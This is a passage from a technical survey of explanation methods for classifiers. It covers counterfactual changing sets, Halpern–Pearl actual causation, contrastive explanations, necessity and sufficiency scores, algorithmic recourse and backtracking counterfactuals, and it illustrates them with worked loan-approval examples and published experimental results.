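For tree ensembles, computing conjunctive counterfactuals took a mean of 2.1 seconds and a median of 0.5, and every run finished. Listing all the closest inputs took a median of 2.2 seconds, but 428 runs, or 11%, reached the limit. Among the runs that finished, the median number of closest inputs was 19 and the largest was 17,697. The researchers couldn't list all the closest inputs for the neural networks, because the listing method works only if each feature's values fall into a finite number of intervals, as the thresholds in decision trees ensure. The conjunctive method took a mean of 0.3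 seconds on the networks.

They also compared it with three programs that return a single altered input. DiCE samples candidates at random and then tries to undo some of the changes. Growing Spheres searches in rings of increasing size around the instance. The third program is a version of Wachter and colleagues' method.

| Method | Mean features changed (trees) | Mean features changed (networks) | Conjunctive set no larger (trees) | Conjunctive set no larger (networks) |
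|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 2.0 | 2.1 | | |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 | 87% | 80% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 | 95% | 97% |
| Wachter | 20.6 | 20.1 | 100% | 99.7% |

Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading this as a general ranking. Wachter's method minimizes the total size of the changes, not their number, and DiCE was about four times as fast on tree ensembles. The figure of 20 features is still surprising, since Wachter and colleagues expected their distance to alter only one or two. Unlike theirs, the version tested scaled each feature from 0 to 1 instead of using the MAD, and it aimed for a predicted probability of 1, which probably pushed the counterfactuals much further than the nearest change of class.

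DiCE sometimes changed fewer features than the conjunctive method. On "promoters", a dataset of DNA sequences, its explanations for the neural network changed 4.2 features on average, compared with 6.1 for the conjunctive method. This can happen because a set from which no feature can be removed may still be larger than another set that changes the outcome, as Applicant D's case shows.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tested whether the other programs changed features unnecessarily. For each altered input the programs returned, they computed a minimal sufficient set. If this set omits a feature that the program changed, that feature could go back to its original value without affecting the new class. For tree ensembles, this was true of at least one changed feature in 23% of DiCE's results and 99% of those from Wachter's method. An unnecessary change of gender, as in Freiesleben's example, could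 therefore be quite common in practice, though minimal changing sets exclude it by definition.

The guarantees were much stronger for tree ensembles than for networks. On average, 58% of features were free in the explanations for trees, or 49% when counting only features the model used. For networks, only 17% were free, and 22% of the explanations covered only the witness. One reason is that the solver often returned a witness very close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any further change could reverse the outcome. Choosing a witness further from the boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and cut the share of explanations that covered only the witness to 12%.

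### Putting the fact and the foil into the logic

A minimal changing set answers the general question "why not some other outcome?" If somebody asks why an image was classified as a bee rather than a fly, a change that makes the classifier output "beetle" doesn't answer the question. The definition is easy to adapt by requiring the new class to be the foil, here "fly", but the 2020 paper notes that its hitting-set result applies only to the general question.

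Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, include the foil in their definition of an explanation. Following Lipton, they hold that an explanation should pair the reasons for the fact with matching reasons for the foil. Their explanations have three parts: something true of the instance, a counterpart that would hold in the imagined case, and a context that the two cases share. The first part together with the context must guarantee the fact and exclude the foil, and the counterpart together with the context must do the reverse. The total length of the three parts must be as small as possible, and among explanations of equal length, they choose the one with the longest shared context.

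They show that this can mean two different things. Suppose one classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. Another labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. Both classify a large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing.

- The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make it small. The white body and webbed feet can stay.
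- The shortest pair of reasons is that it has a pouch, whereas a seagull could have no pouch, a small body and a grey wing. This requires an extra change to the bird, but takes fewer words.

In the lender example, the version that looks for the smallest change ranks giving Applicant A a deposit and giving A a guarantor equally. The version that compares reasons ranks the guarantor first, because a guarantor is enough for approval, while a deposit works only if the applicant also has a job. Someone who wants to understand the rule might prefer that answer, but A may find it easier to save for a deposit.

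Geibinger and colleagues prove that when the instance is fully described and the foil is any other outcome, the smallest-change version yields a minimal changing set with the fewest possible features. They also cover comparisons between two real cases, such as why the lender refused A but approved C. These explanations are hard to compute, since most of the problems belong to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The demonstrations use small decision trees that classify irises, wines and types of glass. In one example, the tree classifies an iris as a versicolor because its petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and it would have classified the flower as a virginica if the petals were wider.

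### What a set of features leaves open

Naming a feature specifies the change only when the feature is yes-or-no. "Income" is a changing set whether an applicant needs another $100 or another $100,000. Amgoud and Cooper object that in such cases the set guarantees only that some change would alter the outcome, without specifying which, and conclude that it is useless to a human user.

They illustrate the difficulty with a classifier that recommends outings. On a freezing day, it recommends the cinema to a friend who likes reading. Temperature is a minimal changing set because the classifier would recommend the beach on a hot day. On a mild day, though, it would still recommend the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper define a stricter kind of explanation, in which every alternative value of the named features must change the outcome. Such explanations are short and reliable, but they don't always exist,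 and there is none for this recommendation.

The conjunctive counterfactual partly addresses the objection, because its witness gives specific values. But the definition accepts any witness, including one with an income of a million. Ignatiev and colleagues mention that a solver could look for the smallest change within the chosen features, which would again require a distance measure. Their way of strengthening the guarantee works against keeping the change small, since a witness further from the boundary may require more of the applicant. A lender would have to decide how much more an applicant should save for greater certainty.

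The definition also allows any feature to change. Alice's gender and her ownership of property are therefore equally good explanations of why she was refused, though only owning property is a plausible goal. Keeping features such as gender fixed would solve this when the purpose is advice, but it would hide gender bias from someone who wants to contest the decision.

Impossible combinations are harder to deal with. Liu and Lorini allow an analyst to exclude inputs that can't occur, such as a pregnant man. Suppose an analyst excludes applicants who have a deposit but no job, on the grounds that people save only when they have steady work. Applicant C's only minimal changing set is then {deposit}, because changing the job alone would produce an excluded applicant and changing both is more than necessary. The explanation omits the job, even though C would lose the deposit, and therefore the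 loan, if C lost the job. The exclusion records that the combination never occurs, but not that losing the job causes the loss of the deposit.

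## The features that actually caused the outcome

Under a causal definition of explanation, Applicant C's job is still relevant, because in the causal model losing the job also means losing the deposit. The best-known causal definition, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, states when one event was an actual cause of another, and several definitions of explanation build on it.

### Three conditions for a cause

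The current version, from 2015, is called the modified definition. Halpern states it for a causal model in a particular context, where a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold.

- AC1: In this context, X has the values x and the outcome occurs.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not occur if an intervention set X to x′ and held W at its actual values.
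- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, it is the "but for" test that lawyers use, which the deposit passes if C would not have got the loan without it. A non-empty W is needed when there is a backup. Suppose C has a relative who would act as guarantor only if C had no deposit. Then C would get the loan even without the deposit, so the deposit fails the but-for test. But C actually has no guarantor, so we can put the guarantor entry in W and hold it at 0. If we then remove the deposit, the lender refuses, so the deposit is a cause.

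### What the earlier versions allowed

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 versions let W take values it does not actually have. This changes the result for Applicant B, who has a job, a deposit and a guarantor. The decision depends on the guarantor if we imagine that B has no job, and on the job if we imagine that B has no guarantor, so both are causes. The earlier versions therefore name each of the three features as a separate cause.

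The modified definition doesn't allow either step, because B does have a job and a guarantor. Under this definition, the causes are the pairs {job, guarantor} and {deposit, guarantor}, and each member of a pair is "part of a cause". Halpern suggests that these parts are often what people ordinarily call causes. He proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

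Imagined values can also produce implausible causes. Applicant E has a job and a guarantor but no deposit, and the job plays no role in E's approval. The 2001 version still counts the job as a cause, because it would be decisive if E had a deposit and no guarantor. The 2005 version blocks this by requiring that, with the job in place, approval must also follow when only some of the imagined changes are made. If we remove the guarantor without adding the deposit, the lender refuses, so the job fails the test.

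| Applicant | Has | 2001 version | 2005 version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | job, deposit, guarantor | job; deposit; guarantor | job; deposit; guarantor | {job, guarantor}; {deposit, guarantor} |
| E | job, guarantor | job; guarantor | guarantor | guarantor |

The modified version needs no such condition. It also makes causes easier to check, although checking them is still NP-hard. All three versions agree whenever a single feature passes the but-for test.

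### When causes are just minimal changing sets

For Applicant B, the modified definition gives the same answer as the list of minimal changing sets. The two match in any model that contains only the features and the decision, provided that no feature affects another. In such a model, intervening on X leaves every other feature at its actual value, so holding W fixed makes no difference. AC2 then requires only that some input with a different class agrees with the instance on everything outside X, which is the definition of a changing set. AC3 makes the set minimal. The only exception is the decision itself, which technically counts as its own cause.

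Chockler and Halpern use the same reasoning in a proof in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024). They take a smallest set of features that can reverse the outcome and show that it meets all three conditions with W empty, because independent features keep their values when others change.

So if the model is this simple, requiring an explanation to name causes adds nothing. The definitions differ when the model has more structure, which can be added in two places.

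Causal links between features can change which features count as causes of a decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a job or a deposit, and everyone with a job saves a deposit while nobody else does. An applicant has both. If we only edit the entries on the form, both must change before the lender refuses, so the minimal changing set is {job, deposit}. In the causal model, losing the job also removes the deposit, so the job is a cause by itself and the deposit is not part of any cause.

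Dependence of this kind can make a cause smaller but not larger. We can always choose W so that all the other features are held fixed, so every changing set meets AC1 and AC2, and either the whole set or part of it is a cause.

The other place is between the features and the decision. Halpern shows, with a story about a forest fire, that adding variables for how an outcome came about can turn part of a cause into a cause. The same thing happens with the lender's software. Here are four programs that approve exactly the same applicants:

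| How the program reaches its decision | Form entries that caused B's approval |
|---|---|
| Goes straight from the form to the decision | {job, guarantor}; {deposit, guarantor} |
| Checks for a guarantor, and looks at the job and deposit only if there isn't one | guarantor |
| Checks the job and deposit, and looks for a guarantor only if they aren't enough | job; deposit |
| Records whether the applicant qualified by job and deposit only, by guarantor only, or by both, and approves in all three cases | job; deposit; guarantor |

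The program that checks for a guarantor first has a variable for "qualified by job and deposit", which is 0 for B because the program never reached that check. If we hold this variable at 0 and remove the guarantor, the program refuses B. So the guarantor is the cause by itself, and B's job and deposit are not part of it.

Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage because including variables for the mechanism in the model suggests that we care about the mechanism. An engineer who wants to know which check let an application through would probably agree. But B could easily misread "your guarantor caused the approval" as a warning not to lose the guarantor, even though any of these programs would approve B's loan without one. The pairs are therefore the better answer for someone in B's position.

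The choice of variables is harder for a neural network because thousands of internal units lie between the input and the output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* mentions the network's layers as possible intermediate variables, whereas Chockler and Halpern's model goes directly from pixels to label. If an analyst included the internal units, different networks that compute the same function could have different causes for the same decision.

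### From causes to explanations

Whether a cause explains an outcome depends on what the listener already knows. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about his job needs to hear about the job, while a listener who already knows where he worked needs to hear what asbestos does to the lungs.

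They represent what a person knows by a set K of contexts, the ones that the person considers possible. In their original definition, X = x explains an outcome relative to K if:

- the outcome occurs in every context in K
- in every context in K where X = x is true, it meets the conditions for a cause, except perhaps minimality
- no smaller part of X would do
- X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the person doesn't already know it

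Halpern later replaced this with a modified definition, which Chockler and Halpern use:

- in every context in K where X = x and the outcome both occur, at least one member of X is part of an actual cause
- in every context in K, setting X to x would bring about the outcome
- no smaller part of X would do
- X = x and the outcome occur together in at least one context in K

The main addition is a guarantee. An explanation must now be enough for the outcome in every case that the listener considers possible.

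Suppose a clerk knows that B has a job and got the loan, but knows nothing about a deposit or a guarantor. This leaves three possible contexts, in which B has a deposit, a guarantor, or both. Under the modified definition, "B has a deposit" is an explanation because, given the job, a deposit ensures approval, and it is a cause or part of one in both contexts where B has it. "B has a guarantor" is an explanation for similar reasons. "B has a job" is not, because the job plays no part in the approval if B has a guarantor and no deposit.

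The original definition gives the same two answers when combined with the earlier definitions of cause. It does much worse with the modified definition, as *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows with other examples. In the clerk's case, "B has a deposit" would no longer count, because if B also has a guarantor, losing the deposit alone doesn't change the outcome. But "B has a deposit and no guarantor" would count, which wrongly implies that the lack of a guarantor helped.

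If the clerk knew nothing about B and considered all eight kinds of applicant possible, the modified explanations would get longer. "A deposit" would no longer guarantee approval, so the clerk would need one of B's two minimal sufficient sets, "a job and a deposit" or "a guarantor".

This match also holds in general. Suppose again that the features are independent and that nothing lies between them and the decision, and let K include every possible input. Setting X to x in every context then produces every input that has those values, so the guarantee means that X is a sufficient set. The requirement about causes is then met automatically, because a sufficient set shares a feature with every minimal changing set, and in this model the minimal changing sets are the causes. The only remaining requirement is that X be minimal.

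Chockler and Halpern prove that, under these assumptions, anything sufficient and minimal includes part of a cause, provided some input would get a different outcome. They also show that this can fail when features depend on one another. Their example has the same form as the generous lender example, where a deposit is enough for approval but is not part of any cause, because the job produced the deposit.

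Apart from two small differences, the modified explanations of a decision are exactly its minimal sufficient sets. First, a modified explanation only has to be true of somebody in K, not necessarily of the applicant in question, so "a guarantor" would explain C's approval even though C has none. Halpern and Pearl note that anyone who wants explanations to be true can add that as a condition. Second, the outcome can count as an explanation of itself, as it does in several of McAreavey and Liu's examples.

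### A cause for the fact and a cause for the foil

None of these definitions mentions a foil. Miller adds one, following Lipton's difference condition. His contrastive cause is a pair, which states the values that some features have and the values they would have had instead. It must meet five conditions:

- the actual values are a cause of the fact, or part of one
- the foil did not occur
- the alternative values would be a cause of the foil, or part of one, in some hypothetical situation that an intervention could produce
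- no feature has the same value on both sides
- the pair includes as many features as the other conditions allow

In his toy classifier, all five features are causes of the label "bee", because changing any one of them would change the label to "unknown". A fly has the same legs and eyes, so the difference condition removes those features. Two contrastive causes remain: a stinger instead of none, and four wings instead of two.

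Neither change alone is enough to produce the label "fly". A bee that lost only its stinger would match nothing in the classifier's table. Miller proves that making all the listed changes together produces the foil, as long as they are consistent with one another. In this example, his definition therefore lists the relevant differences one at a time, while a minimal changing set with "fly" as the foil would contain both the stinger and the wings.

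Under Miller's version for two real cases, an explanation can also include a change in the classifier. Suppose a program labels a five-legged bee "unknown", and a later version that also reads people's annotations labels a similar image "bee". The explanation is the new rule together with the annotation. A definition that compares two inputs under one fixed classifier doesn't allow this explanation.

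Miller turns contrastive causes into explanations by combining Halpern and Pearl's original conditions with the modified definition of cause. McAreavey and Liu criticise this combination. One of their examples has the same form as the lender's rule. In the lender's terms, someone knows that an applicant has a guarantor and that, if the applicant has a job, there is also a deposit. If this person asks why the lender approved the loan rather than refusing it, one explanation under Miller's definition is that the applicant had no job, as opposed to having one. McAreavey and Liu call the corresponding answer in their example "seemingly nonsensical".

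The problem arises because the guarantor is decisive only if the applicant would not have qualified anyway. "A guarantor and no job" therefore counts as an explanation under the original conditions, and the contrast can pick out the missing job. McAreavey and Liu show that the problem comes from the definition of explanation that Miller borrowed, not from his use of a foil. They prove that his contrastive definition amounts to taking parts of an explanation of the fact and of an explanation of the foil, and keeping the features that differ. When they substitute Halpern's modified definition, "no job" is no longer an explanation, and "a guarantor, as opposed to none" becomes one.

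### Why explanations should name causes

Halpern and Pearl define explanation using structural equations mainly because these equations have a direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around. Accounts of explanation based on logic or probability have trouble with this difference, because anyone who knows the position of the sun can calculate either length from the other.

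The argument is weak when applied only to the lender's rule, because the software computes the decision from the form and nobody would explain an applicant's job by citing the approval. Causal direction matters when an explanation concerns how the features are related, as with the job and the deposit.

Miller's reason is that people who ask "why P rather than Q?" want to know where the histories of the two outcomes differ. He cites the philosopher Germund Hesslow on a barn that caught fire. Oxygen was as necessary as the dropped cigarette, but other barns contain oxygen and don't burn, so only the cigarette explains why this one did. This is a good argument for comparing cases. It also supports citing causes, but only if the difference must have helped to produce the outcome. For a bare classifier, every minimal changing set meets that condition.

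In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Sander Beckers gives the more practical reason that people use explanations to decide what to do. Suppose only customers with large savings rent a safety deposit box from the bank. A classifier could learn that everyone with a box is approved, so having a box would be sufficient for it to approve a loan. But renting a box would be a poor way to try to get a loan, because having a box is a result of having savings. Beckers limits this argument to advice, and accepts that explanations without a causal model of the world are appropriate for understanding or auditing the classifier itself.

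### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Few real classifiers have a short list of features that guarantees an outcome, so researchers often use partial explanations. Halpern and Pearl give the example of Victoria, who has a tan. "She went to the Canary Islands" explains the tan only if the weather there was sunny. If the probability of sun, given what the listener knows, is 0.9, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9.

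Mothilal and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use two scores to apply this idea to classifiers. Sufficiency (β) is the probability that the outcome occurs if an intervention sets the feature to its present value. Necessity (α) is the probability that the feature is a cause when the feature and the outcome are both present. In practice, they count a feature as a cause only if changing it alone would change the outcome.

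Chockler and Halpern point out that this is stricter than Halpern's definition, which needs only part of a cause. The choice has a visible effect even on the lender's rule. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the scores for an approval are:

| Feature | Sufficiency | Necessity, if the feature must be decisive alone | Necessity, if part of a cause is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
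| job | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| deposit | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For example, three kinds of approved applicant have a job. Only the kind without a guarantor would lose the loan by losing the job, so the job scores 1/3. The job is also part of a cause for Applicant B, and counting that case raises the score to 2/3.

Mothilal and colleagues used their scores to test LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that rank features by importance. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the instance, while SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. They took 200 random cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. They measured necessity by letting two counterfactual search programs change only one highly ranked feature, and sufficiency by fixing that feature and letting the programs change all the others.

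On a German credit dataset with 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity score above 50%, and many scores were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always reversed the decision. Sufficiency was close to zero on this dataset and on the income data. The exception was a dataset from LendingClub, an American lender, in which one feature is a risk grade that the company assigns to the loan. Changing the grade was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual, but its sufficiency still stayed below 20% in the tests with DiCE, one of the two search programs.

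These results are a good reason not to read "most important feature" as "the feature that decided it", but they are weaker evidence that LIME and SHAP rank features badly. Changing 17 features gives a search program far more freedom than changing one, as the paper partly acknowledges. When several features are each enough for an outcome, as with applicant B's approval, no single one will score well on necessity, however good the ranking. Higher-ranked features did generally score higher on necessity than lower-ranked ones.

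The choice of method made an even bigger difference for a classifier that used more than 200 features to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. DiCE gave most weight to triage information, LIME to the patient's main complaint, and SHAP to demographic features. Analysts who each used only one of these methods could form quite different ideas of the classifier.

Degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004, scores a feature for a single decision instead of averaging over many. The score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the feature decisive. Applicant C's job scores 1, because C would not get the loan without it. Each of Applicant B's three features scores 1/2, because each becomes decisive after one other change. A feature that could never become decisive scores 0. If the features are independent and affect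 the decision directly, the score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal changing set that contains the feature. The score again credits B's features individually, as the earlier definitions did, while still distinguishing them from C's.

### Explaining images

Besides the scores, Chockler and Halpern criticize Mothilal and colleagues' definition of an ideal explanation, which must guarantee the outcome and, in every context where it is true, contain a complete cause. In an election where three people can vote and a single vote is enough for a candidate to win, "Anna voted for the candidate" seems a good explanation of the victory. But if all three voted for the candidate, Anna's vote is only part of the cause, so it doesn't meet the definition. The only explanation that does is that all three voted for the candidate.

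Images often contain several groups of pixels that could each be enough for a classifier's label. A classifier might label a photograph "cat" because of the ears and nose, or because of the tail and hind paws. Each group is an explanation under Halpern's definition, whereas Mothilal and colleagues define the explanation as all the groups together. Chockler and Halpern note that existing programs for explaining image classifiers typically pick out one sufficient part of the image, which fits Halpern's definition better.

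For images, one could compute the sufficiency score of the pixels that show a cat's head by pasting them onto other images and counting how often the classifier labels the result "cat". A small head might rarely be enough, but a large one would score higher because it would cover most of the other image.

The necessity score also depends on which images are considered possible. If they all show the whole cat, changing the head may never change the label, because the body is enough for the label. The head would then score 0 for necessity on the stricter measure, although most people would accept it as an explanation. Including images in which the rest of the cat is hidden solves this.

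Rare outcomes need the opposite treatment. A classifier that detects brain tumours will output "no tumour" for nearly every scan from the general population. Almost any single pixel then appears sufficient for that output, and it may also be part of a cause, since changing it along with others could change the output to "tumour", but it would be useless as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring both scores to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to cover all the likely tumour sites. If the smallest possible tumour has a known size, a grid of healthy pixels with gaps too small for a tumour would also be an adequate explanation.

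This is an advantage of a definition that includes what the listener considers possible. It also gives the analyst a lot of influence over the answer. According to Chockler and Halpern, no program in 2024 could explain the absence of something in an image. Such programs start by ranking the pixels, but every part of the brain matters equally to the answer "no tumour".

They also assume, like Mothilal and colleagues, that pixels are independent, though they admit this is generally false, since if some pixels show a cat's ear, others below them should show an eye. They say no current approach seems to handle such dependence. So the causal definitions have mostly been applied to image classifiers under the assumption of independence, the one setting where they add no causal requirement of their own.

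### What has to stay the same

Beckers drops the assumption of independence and asks what an explanation must include if someone is going to act on it. One of his examples is a lender who approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and whose applicants save 30% of their income on top of an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 gets a refusal. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000. If savings rise with income, just over 85,000 is enough.

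Both statements are true, and the modified definition of cause covers both. They differ only in W, the set of variables held at their actual values, which includes savings in the statement about 100,000 but not in the one about 85,000. Beckers proves that if no feature affects another, the choice of W makes no difference, which fits the result about minimal changing sets.

Beckers argues that even the lower figure can mislead. An applicant told that an income of 85,000 would be enough might reach it but then spend some of the savings, and the lender would refuse again. The explanation holds only if savings continue to follow income. He therefore adds to the definition a set of variables that nobody should interfere with. Unlike a variable held fixed, the applicant's savings should still rise, and the applicant only has to leave them alone.

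Beckers uses the same idea to define actual cause differently. Roughly, a feature's value is a cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation that some other value would have made worse. Suppose an applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, of which 50,000 was the initial deposit. The lender would approve this applicant at any income, because the initial deposit alone contributes 250,000 to the total. So on the modified definition the income is not a cause by itself. On Beckers's definition, an income of 250,000, as opposed to 200,000, is a cause, because only the higher income guarantees the loan whatever happens to the savings. This is useful to an applicant who wants to change jobs and spend their savings.

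When the features are independent, Beckers's causes are the parts of minimal sufficient sets. Applicant B's job, deposit and guarantor each count as a cause, as they did under Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition. A feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal changing set, so in this setting Beckers and Halpern agree on which features matter and differ only in how they group them.

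Beckers assumes a complete, correct and deterministic causal model, and he acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain. The lender in his example would need to know how much of any rise in income each applicant would save.

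## Changes that respect how features cause one another

Beckers's loan example comes from earlier work on recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a nearest-change explanation gives an applicant the feature values that would change the decision, but not the actions that would bring them about. An explanation meant as advice should describe an action and take account of all its effects. On this view, a counterfactual input has to be one that could arise in the applicant's world.

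### Recourse by intervention

In the loan example, salary + 5 × savings must reach 225,000. The applicant has a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, which leaves them 25,000 short. Either saving another 5,000 or getting a raise of 25,000 with savings unchanged would be enough.

Karimi and colleagues suppose instead that people save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + other savings

"Other savings" is a background condition that differs from person to person. To find what a raise of 10,000 would do for this applicant, they follow Judea Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual in a causal model.

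1. Abduction: use the known facts to work out the background conditions. The applicant's other savings are 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Action: replace the equation for salary with the new value, 85,000.
3. Prediction: solve the equations with the same background conditions. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, exactly enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the score, so a raise of 10,000 makes up the whole shortfall.

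Karimi and colleagues define recourse as the smallest action whose predicted result gets the desired decision. They measure an action's size by counting only the changes that the applicant makes deliberately, each divided by that feature's range in the data. By this measure, the raise in their simulated data is about half as large a change as saving another 5,000, which a nearest-change explanation recommends. This ratio implies that salaries ranged about four times as widely as savings.

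The raise has the smaller total only because the extra 3,000 in savings isn't counted. If it were, as it is in a distance between inputs, the total for the raise would be about 10% larger than for the nearest change. Leaving the savings out makes sense for someone who saves out of habit, but less so for someone who has to give something up to save.

Ignoring causal relations can also produce advice that fails. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a team growing rice can choose the altitude of its paddy. A classifier might predict a better yield for a higher paddy at the same temperature, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so moving uphill might not change the prediction. They prove that acting on a nearest-change explanation generally produces the input it describes only if the changed features affect no other features. Saving another 5,000 meets this condition,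 since salary doesn't depend on savings.

They also tried the method on German credit data, with a model in which age and gender affect the size of a loan, which in turn affects the repayment period. One high-risk applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest change was to be six years older. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. It took 42% less effort than the nearest change. For 50 rejected people, nearest changes took on average 39% more effort than interventions under one classifier and 65% more under another. Only the size of this gap is informative, because the method minimizes the same measure of effort that the test uses, under the same causal model, so interventions were certain to require less.

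A causal model also allows finer distinctions between features and between actions. A credit score can change only through other features, such as salary, so an action can affect it but cannot set it directly. Someone who borrows from relatives to increase their savings can go on saving 30% of their salary, so the new money should be added to the savings equation instead of replacing it. A new job might change income and length of employment at once.

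### Keeping the equations and changing the background

An intervention overrides one of the causal model's equations. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes an alternative that keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions.

The two approaches can give different decisions for the same change. Applicant D has no job, deposit or guarantor. In the causal model from the first section, people have a deposit only if they have a job and a low rent. Suppose D had a deposit. An intervention adds the deposit and leaves D without a job, so the lender still refuses. Backtracking also changes the causes of the deposit, giving D a job and a low rent, so the lender approves.

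Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare the approaches on a model with three variables:

- X = U₁
- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

If we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, the background conditions U₁, U₂ and U₃ must be 1, 1 and −1. We can then ask what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3.

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention replaces the equation for Y | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking changes only U₂ | 1 | 3 |
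| Backtracking changes only U₁ | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking changes U₁ and U₂ equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The intervention gives a single answer, but backtracking gives infinitely many, because U₁ and U₂ only have to add up to 3. The backtracking definition therefore also needs a probability for each alternative background, given the actual one. If small changes in U₁ and U₂ are equally likely, the most probable answer is the one in the last row. If U₁ hardly ever changes, the answer approaches that of the intervention. The analyst has to choose these probabilities and can base them on a distance, so backtracking has much the same problem of scale as the nearest-change definition.

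The method explains a classifier's decision by assuming a different outcome and finding the input that would most probably have led to it. A doctor reasons the same way from a symptom to its likely cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend the method for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision, but accept that interventions are right for recourse. They cite psychological experiments in which people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly did not when asked about its effects.

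Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge. Suppose two features always have the same value. The first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, or a background condition might cause both. Backtracking gives the same answers in all three cases. But it loses the cause-to-effect direction that Halpern and Pearl wanted explanations to have. It implies, for example, that if a flagpole's shadow had been longer at the same time of day, the flagpole would have been taller.

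### Closeness in two senses

BRACE, a method by Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, combines backtracking with the nearest-change definition. Let u be the background conditions that produce the instance x, and u′ those that produce the altered input x′. Among the inputs that receive the desired outcome, BRACE looks for the one that minimizes

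d(x, x′) + λ · d(u, u′)

If λ is 0, the result is a nearest-change explanation. As λ grows, the result approaches that of *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023), which uses only the distance between backgrounds.

The method assumes that somebody knows the equations and that each input comes from exactly one background. If the background conditions can take any value, every input obeys the equations, so the causal laws exclude nothing and the causal model affects only which inputs count as close. For example, a salary of 75,000 with savings of 30,000 is possible for someone whose other savings are 7,500 instead of 2,500. Laws about yes-or-no features can be stricter, like the one that rules out a deposit without a job.

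Fatemi and colleagues tested BRACE on the German credit data, using the same causal graph as Karimi and colleagues. One applicant the classifier labelled high-risk was a 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Loan ÷ months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest change | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
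| Cheapest intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Background distance only | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

They argue that BRACE gives more practical advice because it raises the monthly payment by 25% to 38%, while the nearest change and the cheapest intervention raise it by 46%. A second applicant's results followed a similar pattern.

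This is weak evidence that BRACE is better than recourse by intervention. Karimi and colleagues assumed that applicants couldn't directly change the length of the loan, which would rule out the answer that Fatemi and colleagues attribute to Karimi's method. Comparing monthly payments also favours the method that uses only background distance, although following its advice would mean waiting three years.

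Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, if the classifier and the equations are linear and the distances are convex, some value of λ gives an input at least as close to the original as the closest input that an intervention can produce, for the same change in the background. The distance for an intervention now includes its knock-on changes. BRACE does have a clear computational advantage, because it doesn't need to search every combination of features that an applicant might act on.

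### LEWIS: scores from a causal diagram

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) describes LEWIS, a system named after David Lewis that uses past decisions and a causal diagram and doesn't need the equations. The diagram shows which features affect which, but not by how much.

In LEWIS, a feature's sufficiency score for a refused applicant is the probability that a better value would have led to approval. Its necessity score for an approved applicant is the probability that a worse value would have led to refusal. Mothilal and colleagues use the same names, but their sufficiency score fixes the feature at its present value. LEWIS also counts the effects a feature has through other features, so the score for a job would include the effect of the deposit that the job makes possible.

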